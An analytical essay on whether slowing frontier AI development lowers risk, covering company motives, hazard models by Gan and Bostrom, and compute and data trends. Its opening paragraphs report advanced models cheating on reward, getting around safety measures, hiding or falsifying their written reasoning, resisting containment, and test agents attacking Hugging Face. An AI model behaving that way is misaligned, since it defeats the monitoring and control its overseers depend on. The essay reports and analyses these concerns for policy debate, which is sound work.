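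By late November the reported mood was darker. Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and staff have found them difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

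One technical worry behind this is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety measures. Another is that the most advanced models, according to Mills's sources, sometimes hide the reasoning they write out before acting, or write a misleading version of it. If so, reading that reasoning, one of researchers' main methods for catching bad behaviour, is least reliable for the models where it matters most.

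Two dozen sources are a small fraction of the staff of two large companies, and alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than their colleagues do. "Many employees" could mean a tenth or a half. Still, the sources have seen models that no outside survey respondent has, and neither company denied the account. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

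Anthropic's reply is a good answer to a proposal to keep the strongest models for internal use only. That restriction would protect the public from misuse by customers but not from a model that escapes from a test, and the company could still use its models to build stronger ones. Some employees told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety, which is the same suspicion outsiders have about the calls to slow down.

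### Who gains from a slowdown?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from The Conversation, suggests several ways the leading companies could profit from a slowdown. A slowdown might delay stricter laws, such as the Sanders bill. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports might keep smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, from catching up. The companies could earn back what they spent on existing models. And a pause would give them a respectable excuse if their models had stopped improving.

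The last of these suggestions now looks weak, given what the unreleased models did in the following two months. The idea that a slowdown would help companies recover their costs is more plausible, since a company could spend less on training while it continued to sell. But a slowdown could also hurt them. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) calls optimism about AI the main driver of the past year's stock market gains. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors that growth should slow is unlikely to raise the share price.

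Whether the proposals would keep out competitors depends on their details. Anthropic's framework would exempt companies with modest revenue and research budgets, so it would do little to stop a start-up. A waiting period before new models join AI research would set the leader back most, because the leader has the models that speed up research most. Export controls, however, are meant to hold back Chinese developers. That is one of Amodei's declared aims, and it would help Anthropic commercially whether or not it made anyone safer. China calls the proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to the title of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

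The same suspicion applies to the other side. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train models, so a general slowdown would probably reduce its sales, and Huang says no new rules are needed. Meta has spent heavily to catch up with the leaders, and a common speed limit could leave it permanently behind. But one could just as easily argue that a limit would mainly restrain the leaders and let Meta catch up, and Zuckerberg opposes it anyway. One can usually find a financial motive for whatever position a company takes, so motives are a poor guide to which position is right.

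### What a motive shows

A motive matters when listeners have to take someone's word for something. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing down, and that a company head would call for a slowdown 80 percent of the time if it were. What the listener should conclude from hearing the call depends on *q*, the probability that the same person would make it even if there were no such danger:

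new belief = (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × *q*).

The values of *q* below are invented.

| The speaker | *q* | Belief after the call |
|---|---|---|
| Would lose from a slowdown | 2% | 91% |
| Has no stake in it | 10% | 67% |
| Would gain from it | 60% | 25% |
| Would say the same either way | 80% | 20% |

A selfish motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't turn the warning into evidence of safety. A listener who hears that Amodei would profit from a slowdown should go back to what they believed before he spoke, rather than conclude that the danger is invented.

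A speaker's motive does not affect an argument that listeners can check for themselves. Anyone can work out how long a nine-month lead lasts if the leading developer works at three-quarters speed. But outsiders depend on a company's own account of the size of its lead or the behaviour of an unreleased model. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone assessing a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. That seems right for claims outsiders cannot check, whether they are reassurances from Zuckerberg or warnings from Amodei.

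Some critics question the motives behind warnings of extinction but still support slowing AI. In Tribe (2026), *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, says he suspects that technology leaders may be promoting fears of extinction for marketing, for money and to keep out new competitors. He also says he would love to see a global agreement to slow AI development.

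Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, takes a similar view of Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But he thinks Amodei's concern comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf complains that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and expects the company to revise any part that gets in its way.

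"Every part" goes too far, given who would bear most of the cost of a waiting period. Karpf is more convincing on the embedded evaluators, because he explains how self-interest would compromise their work. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar salaries, the money will come from people who are heavily invested in the company. If they earn a fifth as much, the good ones will eventually apply to Anthropic, and will know this while writing their reports. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

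Nothing has tested this so far. METR published its finding about Anthropic's faster progress, but Amodei was already making much the same point. The test will come when evaluators find something the company wants to keep quiet. A law could reduce the problem by giving evaluators public funding and a right of access that the company can't withdraw. Amodei wants governments to require evaluators, so his critics could hold him to that. Karpf also wants regulators to use the powers they have. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could be much more aggressive in holding the industry liable for the harm its products cause.

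## Whether delay lowers the risk

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models, which anyone can check, to work out whether a delay would lower the risk. Their results differ mostly because their assumptions differ, so the models are most useful for showing which assumptions matter. The simplest case has a single developer and no rival that could overtake it.

### Having a system and advancing it

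Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, sets out such a model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. It covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats the best human experts at nearly all mental work. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its hazard is the chance per month that it happens, given that it hasn't happened yet:

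hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × rate of change of *F*] × *e*^(−*S*).

The term *h*(*F*), which Gan calls state hazard, is the danger of having a system with capability *F* in use for a month. It builds up with time because a system that is in use for longer has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. The term *k*(*F*) is the danger of each gain in capability, which exists because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model. Multiplying *k*(*F*) by the speed of the gain gives the monthly step hazard. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves both dangers for the current system and every later one.

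Gan adds up the hazard over all the months to get a total, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − *e*^(−*H*). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a total of 0.12, which means an 11 percent chance.

Suppose safety research achieves nothing, so *S* stays at zero. A developer who goes half as fast spends twice as long at each level of capability, which doubles the total state hazard. The step hazard is half as large each month but lasts twice as long, so its total doesn't change. Slowing down therefore raises the total risk. In one of Gan's examples, a rule that holds capability research to 7.7 percent of a company's compute stretches the 18 months to 30 and, under this assumption, adds 5.4 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe.

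In this model, slower research lowers the risk only if people learn enough in the extra time. That depends on each step being equally dangerous however fast the developer takes it. If hurried staff skip tests, slowing down makes each step safer even when nobody learns anything new about alignment. Hurried staff seem likely to skip some tests, so the equation probably understates the case for a steady slowdown.

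### When a month of waiting pays

Now suppose a developer stops for a month and then carries on exactly as it would have done. The month adds the state hazard of the current system, *w*. Research during the month removes a fraction *m* of all the hazard still ahead, *A*. For a short pause, waiting therefore lowers the total hazard if

*m* × *A* > *w*.

In Gan's scenario, *m* is about 0.086 when the company keeps its usual 5 percent of compute on safety research, and the total hazard at full speed is 1.386. The table shows the formula's results for three possible start times for a pause.

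| Pause starts | Hazard added by a month of waiting | Later hazard removed by the month's research | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| Month 15, about halfway up the capability scale | 0.051 | 0.090 | 0.039 |
| Month 17 | 0.183 | 0.057 | −0.126 |

Waiting lowers the overall risk until shortly before month 16. It adds little risk at first because the first system isn't very dangerous, and nearly all the hazard lies ahead, where new knowledge can reduce it. By month 17, the current system is itself dangerous and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

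At the beginning, a month's wait would lower the risk even if safety research were about fifty times less productive than Gan assumes. This helps the case for delay, because nobody knows how productive safety research is. But the result depends on how the danger is spread over time, and Gan assumes that three quarters of it falls in the last three months. If the first system were already very dangerous, waiting with it would add much more risk.

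A 12-month pause at the beginning adds 12 × 0.086 = 1.03 to *S*, which multiplies all later hazard by *e*^(−1.03), or 0.36. That hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.493, and the year of waiting adds 0.018. The new total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

Both percentages are inputs to the scenario, so the result is not evidence that a year's pause would lower the risk that much. They come from an example by the AI Futures Project, which judged that the risk would be 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent if outside assessors measured each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats the cap as a 12-month pause and chooses *m* so that the pause lowers the risk to 40 percent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), which extends the model to two countries, says that the numbers "describe a scenario". Other estimates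 are much lower. For example, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent.

The risk depends on how a company uses its compute as well as on the date. If the compute freed by the pause goes to safety research, the remaining risk is 15 percent instead of 40. A company can also lower the risk without delaying anything, an approach that someone who opposes any slowdown could still support. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* describes a company that moves compute from its customers to safety researchers early on, while capability research continues as before. The risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a version with a lower starting risk, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months' service.

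The best time to pause depends on whether knowledge gained early stays useful. If it does, Gan finds that pausing at once is best. If half of it becomes useless as models improve, and stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, the best 12-month pause starts in month 9. That pause leaves a 27 percent risk, only slightly less than the 30 percent from pausing at once. In this scenario, pausing too early raises the risk only slightly, but pausing in the last few weeks can do harm.

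A government also can't promise both low risk and a short delay if it doesn't know how productive safety research is. Gan considers capping hazard at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 57 times the combined cap. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, producing enough knowledge to meet the cap takes at least 17 months, even with all compute devoted to it. That fits within 30 months, the normal 18 plus a year's delay. If safety research is half as productive, it takes at least 34 months, and no rule can meet the cap with only a year's delay.

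### The deaths a delay would cause

Gan's model includes only the danger from AI, not the deaths that Andreessen says slowing AI would cause. We can roughly estimate how much a year's delay would have to reduce that danger to outweigh those deaths.

Suppose that advanced AI would avert 30 million deaths a year. That is about half of all deaths, going by the figure of 170,000 a day in Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A year's delay then costs 30 million lives. If only the 8.3 billion people now alive count, the delay breaks even when it lowers the chance of everyone dying by

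30 million ÷ 8.3 billion = 0.36 percentage points.

How hard this is to achieve depends on how large the risk is to begin with.

| Chance that AI kills everyone if nobody delays | Share of this risk that a year's delay must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | More than all of it |
| 1% | 36% |
| 5% | 7% |
| 20% | 2% |

So a person who puts the risk at 5 percent, the low end of the median answer in the survey Grace cited, should accept a year's delay if they expect it to remove at least a fourteenth of the danger, which is a modest requirement. But each further year loses another 30 million lives and has less risk left to remove. By this calculation, no further delay can be worth it once the risk is below 0.36 percent. The calculation therefore supports a limited delay and argues against an endless one.

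Counting years of life instead of lives lowers the threshold, and so favours delay, only if AI's medical benefits are modest. Many of those who die in a given year are old. If AI gave the 30 million people an average of 10 more years, they would lose 300 million years of life to the delay. If humanity died out, 8.3 billion people would lose perhaps 40 years each, or 332 billion years in total, so the threshold would be 0.09 percentage points. But if AI also ended ageing, those who died waiting would each lose centuries of life, and so would everyone else from extinction. The threshold would then be back near 0.36 points.

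Counting future people makes a far bigger difference. If a trillion people who might live later matter as much as those alive now, the threshold falls to 0.003 percentage points, or about one chance in 34,000. The trillion is an invented figure, but at present birth rates that many people would be born in less than 8,000 years. Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) showed that if future people matter equally, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

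Someone who takes that view still has a reason not to wait forever, because something else may destroy humanity first. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that superintelligence could reduce most other dangers, such as those from synthetic biology, so delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, in effect concludes that people should launch AGI once another year of safety work would remove less risk than the other dangers would add in that year. If those dangers add 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, waiting remains worthwhile until a year's safety work would remove less than about that much.

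### Wealth against survival

AI might also make people much richer. In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction this would justify. In his model, a planner decides how many years, *T*, to run AI before stopping for good. While AI runs, consumption grows by 10 percent a year and there is a 1 percent chance each year that everyone dies. The planner chooses *T* to maximise the probability of survival multiplied by how well off the survivors are.

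The answer depends on how much people gain from being richer when they are already rich. Suppose that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, which economists call log utility. Jones values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, so the planner maximises

*e*^(−0.01*T*) × (6 + 0.1*T*).

This is highest at *T* = 40. By then there is a one-in-three chance that everyone has died, but if people survive, they consume about 50 times as much as before. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, quotes Jones as saying it is surprising that anyone would accept such a gamble. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the same planner never runs AI.

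If extra consumption loses value somewhat faster (a parameter in the utility function rises from 1 to 2), the planner stops after four or five years, with about a 4 percent chance of extinction. Nobody has observed how much people value a 50-fold rise in consumption within 40 years, so evidence can't easily settle which planner is right. But probably few people who already live comfortably would accept a one-in-three chance of death to become 50 times richer. Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lengthens their lives, because extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra goods.

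In the simple model, the yearly risk never falls, however long the planner waits, and it disappears when the planner turns AI off. The model can therefore help in judging how much danger is worth accepting for wealth, but not whether to wait until AI is safer, which is the option most supporters of a pause want.

### Bostrom on timing

Bostrom does allow for safety research during a delay. He deliberately considers only the interests of people who are alive now, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, he calculates, people would live about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately gives people a longer expected life than never launching it whenever

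(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

But few people would choose between launching now and never launching. If safety research lowers the risk over time, the delay that maximises expected life is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

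where *p* is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which research lowers it. The yearly chance of dying from other causes is *m*₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Bostrom's results include these:

| Risk if launched today | Safety research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
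|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when the risk is high and safety research makes slow but steady progress. If research hardly helps, people die waiting for little benefit, and if it progresses very fast, they don't need to wait long. The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. With a 50 percent risk and safety progress of 1 percent a year, valuing each later year 3 percent less than the one before raises the best delay from zero to 29 years, because the centuries of extra life then count for much less.

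Many critics reject the premise that only existing people count. One reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a faint hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the premise all things considered, but that it may be one part of a better moral view. So 97 percent is not a risk he thinks people should accept. Many living people care whether humanity continues after them, so even counting only their wishes would probably favour longer delays than those in the table.

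Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until they have the capability and then pausing before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest when researchers can study the finished system. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and safety research removes 5 percent of the risk a year until then. After the system arrives, the rate rises to 70 percent a year for the first few months, then falls to 25 percent for the following year. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best pause after arrival is 1.3 years. Developers in this scenario should also finish the system sooner if they can.

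In Gan's model, by contrast, a pause near the end adds risk. The models differ mainly because Bostrom assumes that a finished system is no threat to humanity while researchers study it, whereas Gan assumes that it is dangerous every month. Bostrom does shorten the pause because nearly finished systems could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build weapons. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test, and employees have since reported trouble containing stronger models. Unless containment improves, pausing only at the last moment looks riskier than Bostrom estimates.

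### Growth as protection

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological growth can make humanity safer in the long run. The basic model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) has only state hazard. The total risk is

sum over all levels of technology of (danger per year at that level × years spent there).

If each level of technology carries a fixed risk per year, doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level and so halves the total risk. Stopping is not safe if the present level carries some risk. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. People can survive for long only if they reach a level of technology at which the risk falls towards zero, so it is better to get there quickly.

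The basic model gives no reason to expect such a safe level, but the paper argues that rising wealth provides one. As people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, so they will give up more of it to stay alive. A government that responds to this will tolerate dangerous technologies at first and spend heavily on safety later, so the danger rises and then falls. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is usually positive and may easily be high.

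This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but weak support for racing to build frontier AI. It holds only if everything that affects the risk, including safety measures, speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a pace that doesn't depend on technology. In that case, faster technology can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. Frontier AI resembles this example if laws and inspections take the same time however fast the models improve. A reader of an early version of their work, discussed in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, raised a similar point from the writer Wei Dai, that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and gets less effort, so slower growth would give safe AGI more time.

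The argument is also weaker if the danger comes from developing technologies rather than having them. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, running it sooner doesn't change the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that differential development may do more good than changing the speed of everything.

### Compute overhang

Unused compute that builds up during a pause, called a compute overhang, could cancel part of the pause's benefit. As Alexander explains, people would face one much stronger model after the pause, instead of a series of slightly better ones whose faults they could find and fix.

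Suppose that research capacity doubles every year and that the work left before some dangerous level would take 12 months at today's rate. (Gan's scenario has the same doubling: compute doubles every six months, but it takes four times the compute to double the speed of research.) If research continues without a pause, the amount of work done after *T* years, measured in years of work at today's rate, is

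(2^*T* − 1) ÷ ln 2.

This reaches 1 after 0.76 years, or 9.1 months. If everyone pauses for 12 months first, capacity has doubled by the time they resume, so the work takes only 5.2 months. Because the work is about four months shorter, the 12-month pause delays the dangerous level by only 8.0 months. Researchers also have 5.2 months instead of 9.1 to learn from the models that come just before it.

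In Gan's model, this compression is an advantage because the developer spends less time with dangerous systems. A 12-month pause at the beginning lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, though a pause that starts after about month 13 raises it. This result again assumes that each step is equally dangerous at any speed, which people who worry about an overhang deny. If a step taken twice as fast is twice as dangerous, the pause raises the total step hazard by 74 percent, and safety research during the pause would have to remove 43 percent of the hazard to offset the increase. At the rate in Gan's scenario, a year of research removes 64 percent, so the pause would still help, but only because the scenario assumes that research is quite productive.

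The example also assumes that companies keep buying chips at the usual rate while banned from training new models. If they bought fewer, the overhang would be smaller.

| Research capacity during the 12-month pause | Time needed for the work left afterwards | Delay to the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles as usual | 5.2 months | 8.0 months |
| Grows half as fast | 6.9 months | 9.8 months |
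| Doesn't grow | 9.1 months | 12.0 months |

Companies would still need chips to serve their customers during a pause. But *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites the 2026 accounts of one frontier company, which show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so a pause could remove much of the reason to buy more. The length of the pause probably matters, because a company that knows it can resume in six months has good reason to keep building data centres, while one that doesn't know when it can resume may cancel orders. An overhang is therefore a stronger objection to a short pause with a fixed end than to a long one.

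Supporters of a pause can also argue that other technologies don't seem to leap forward when a restraint ends. A long halt can even slow later progress, because experienced staff leave and suppliers close. The United States built very few nuclear plants for decades, and the new reactor that opened in Georgia in 2023 was years late and far over budget. But no important input to reactors was doubling every year during those decades, whereas chips would keep improving during an AI pause for use in phones, games and existing AI services. The lack of precedents makes a sudden jump after a pause less certain, but it is not strong evidence against one.

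Companies also don't have to use all their new compute as soon as a pause ends. Gan calculates that after a year's pause a company could follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for customers and safety research. Every level of capability would then arrive a year late, and progress in the last stretch would be no faster than it would have been without the pause. Few companies would do this voluntarily, so someone would have to limit their research after the pause as well as during it.

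## The argument that AI research grows with data and compute

Every calculation about the value of a delay assumes that somebody could bring one about. The organic growth argument denies this. Its supporters think AI research grows by itself wherever people have enough data and computing power, so holding it back in one place achieves little. Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

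1. AI progress comes mainly from more compute and data, and better methods follow once these exist.
2. Compute and data grow for reasons that no policy on AI research controls.
3. Many groups can then make the same advances, so restraining some of them changes who makes an advance and, slightly, when.
4. No authority can bind all of these groups.
5. Therefore, nobody can enforce a general slowdown.

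Whether an authority could bind every group depends on how well it could control chips and on what rival states would accept, which are separate questions. The other premises are about how AI research works, so people can check them against measurements and history. Even if they are all true, they don't all support the conclusion. If progress depended entirely on compute, a government that could limit compute could limit progress. The first premise, taken alone, is therefore closer to a reason to think a slowdown is possible.

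### How progress divides between compute and methods

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes the long-run improvement of AI to large increases in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency. It cites a 2020 study in which language models' errors fell smoothly as researchers increased compute, data and model size over six orders of magnitude. Few people in the field dispute that more of these inputs produces better models, but it is harder to work out how much each input contributes.

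Researchers usually express improvements in methods as equivalent increases in compute. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, it is equivalent to tripling the compute. Researchers multiply this efficiency gain by the actual compute to get "effective compute". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts annual growth at about 5-fold for the compute used to train the largest models, and at 2-fold to 6-fold for efficiency.

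Suppose that compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grows 13.5-fold. Scores on AI tests tend to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute is multiplied by the same number, so the natural measure of speed is the logarithm. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving as before, the share of the original speed that remained would be

ln 3 ÷ (ln 4.5 + ln 3) = 1.10 ÷ 2.60 = 42 percent.

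Progress that used to take a year would then take about two years and five months, which is a large slowdown but far from a halt.

The result depends heavily on the efficiency figure, and estimates of it differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several. One, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year (with a margin of error from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists an estimate of 10-fold for the whole process of building a model, not just pre-training. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold.

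| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the estimate | Speed left if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 32% |
| 2.7-fold | The 231 language models in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 40% |
| 6-fold | High end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 54% |
| 10-fold | Whole process of building a model, from Cunningham and colleagues | 60% |
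| 60-fold | High end in *The Closing Window* | 73% |

Prices are a poor substitute for these estimates. The price of a given level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, but part of the drop comes from cheaper hardware and from extra training that makes a model cheaper to run.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute a much bigger role. They analysed how 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored on a broad test called MMLU-Pro, and separated the effects of compute, methods shared across the field, and whatever makes one company's models better than another's (the "secret sauce"). They conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Over that period, the top model's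 compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared methods improved only 7.5-fold.

The 5,000-fold figure probably exaggerates the trend, because the best early model in their data is Meta's Llama 2, although GPT-4, a much stronger model, was already out. At 4.5-fold a year, compute would have grown about 20-fold in two years. With the same 7.5-fold gain in methods, compute's share falls to about 60 percent, close to the 58 percent in the worked example. Their data also end before most of the recent gains from post-training. So compute has been the largest single input, as the first premise says, at least on the older and lower estimates of efficiency, but the evidence probably doesn't support a stronger word than "mainly".

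### Methods that work better at scale

The worked example treats compute and methods as independent. They may not be, because some methods help more when a developer has more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found this effect when they tried to reconstruct an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

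They took a small modern language model, removed improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than half. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Other improvements from published research brought the total gain in small models to less than 100-fold, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

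Gundlach and colleagues found much of the efficiency gain when they compared models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the large training runs of 2023 gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. A new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data also brought larger gains at larger scales. On a log scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

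The 352 figure is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023 had. The study also didn't cover the reinforcement learning behind many later gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates efficiency by assuming that a new method helps equally at every scale. It notes that the gain could instead grow with the compute budget, but leaves the question to future work. The answer makes a considerable difference to what a freeze on compute would do.

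Cunningham and colleagues cite the same research group for a gain of 1.5-fold a year at small scale, compared with 2.5-fold at the frontier. If a freeze cut efficiency growth from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, only 16 percent of the original speed would remain. That estimate is probably too low for a freeze that began today, because developers would be stuck at a very large scale, where a new design could show its benefits immediately. But they might have trouble finding such a design. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that works well only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers can't easily tell which ideas are worth testing at large scale.

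Methods may also depend on compute because researchers need it for experiments. Suppose the number of researchers and the compute for experiments each triple every year, as they roughly have, and contribute equally to better methods. If experimental compute stops growing, research effort grows only by the square root of 3, or 1.7-fold, a year. If efficiency grows as fast as research effort, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, progress eventually slows to 21 percent of its original speed.

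| What happens to methods when training compute stops growing | Yearly gain in efficiency | Speed left |
|---|---|---|
| They improve as before | 3-fold | 42% |
| They also lack growing compute for experiments | 1.7-fold | 21% |
| They improve only as fast as at small scale | 1.5-fold | 16% |

If a government limited only the size of training runs, the result would be closer to the first row, because companies could still expand their experiments. If it stopped the growth of all AI computing, the result would be closer to the other two rows. AI systems that do research could raise all three figures, because they would add to the research effort without anyone hiring more people.

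All this supports the claim that compute helps people find methods and makes those methods more valuable. It doesn't show that methods appear automatically. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, after allowing for size and release date, a model near the bottom of the range would need 41 times as much compute to match one near the top. Some of that gap reflects specialised models rather than skill, but it would be much smaller if having compute were enough to produce good methods.

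### Where data runs short

Data gets less attention than compute in this debate, partly because it is harder to count. A common formula for the compute that a training run needs is

compute = 6 × number of parameters × amount of data.

Gundlach and colleagues studied Chinchilla scaling, the rule that developers should increase parameters and data at the same rate. Each then grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the data must grow 2.1-fold a year, or 43-fold in five years. People don't write twice as much useful text every year, so developers who follow the rule will eventually run out of good new text. Gundlach and colleagues note that developers may have to accept worse material as datasets grow.

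A shortage of text need not stop progress. Some better methods get more out of the same data, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has been of this type. Companies also make up for the shortage by using compute to generate artificial data. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and helps less in biology or robotics, where somebody has to run an experiment and wait. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists collecting data from real-world experiments among the things that could hold AI back even if models became good researchers.

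The growth of data has therefore become less "organic" than it was when developers collected text that people had put online for other reasons. Companies now pay experts to write examples and suppliers to build simulated tasks for models to practise on. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what this costs, so nobody outside the companies can say how tightly data limits them. But data made specifically to train AI will stop accumulating if people stop training AI.

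### Who pays for the compute

The second premise was more plausible when AI researchers used hardware that companies had developed for other customers. Chips improved because people wanted faster computers and better games, and no rule about AI research would have changed that.

Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, explains only a small part of today's growth in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues put this improvement at 32-fold over ten years, or about 1.4-fold a year, which in log terms is 23 percent of a 4.5-fold yearly increase in training compute. The rest comes from buying more chips, running them for longer, and designing chips specially for AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also counts larger investments in hardware as a separate cause of growth, alongside better hardware and more efficient algorithms.

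The supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so it doubles about every seven months. Companies buy chips at that rate because they expect AI to keep improving and to be profitable, not because of a trend in computing that would have happened anyway.

Revenue from AI helps pay for more compute, which makes better models, which bring in more revenue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and has been growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the developers' budgets come largely from investors betting on future models.

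This dependence on investors is a problem for the premise, because a credible law against training more capable models would make those bets much less attractive. A policy on research would therefore affect the supply of compute too. Some demand for compute would remain, since companies would still have customers to serve.

Growth at this rate also can't continue indefinitely, with or without a policy. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, spending on the largest run has to grow 3.2-fold a year. If the largest run costs $1 billion now, the largest run in five years would cost over $300 billion. Cunningham and colleagues name electricity, capital and the size of the economy as possible limits. If spending instead stayed flat while chips and methods improved as usual, about 56 percent of the speed would remain, or less if methods depend on scale.

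A supporter of the organic growth argument could instead claim only that no single company controls the growth of compute, because each expects its rivals to build if it doesn't. This weaker claim is much easier to believe, but it is about competition, which an agreement or a law could in principle change, rather than a process outside anyone's control.

### Inventions made twice

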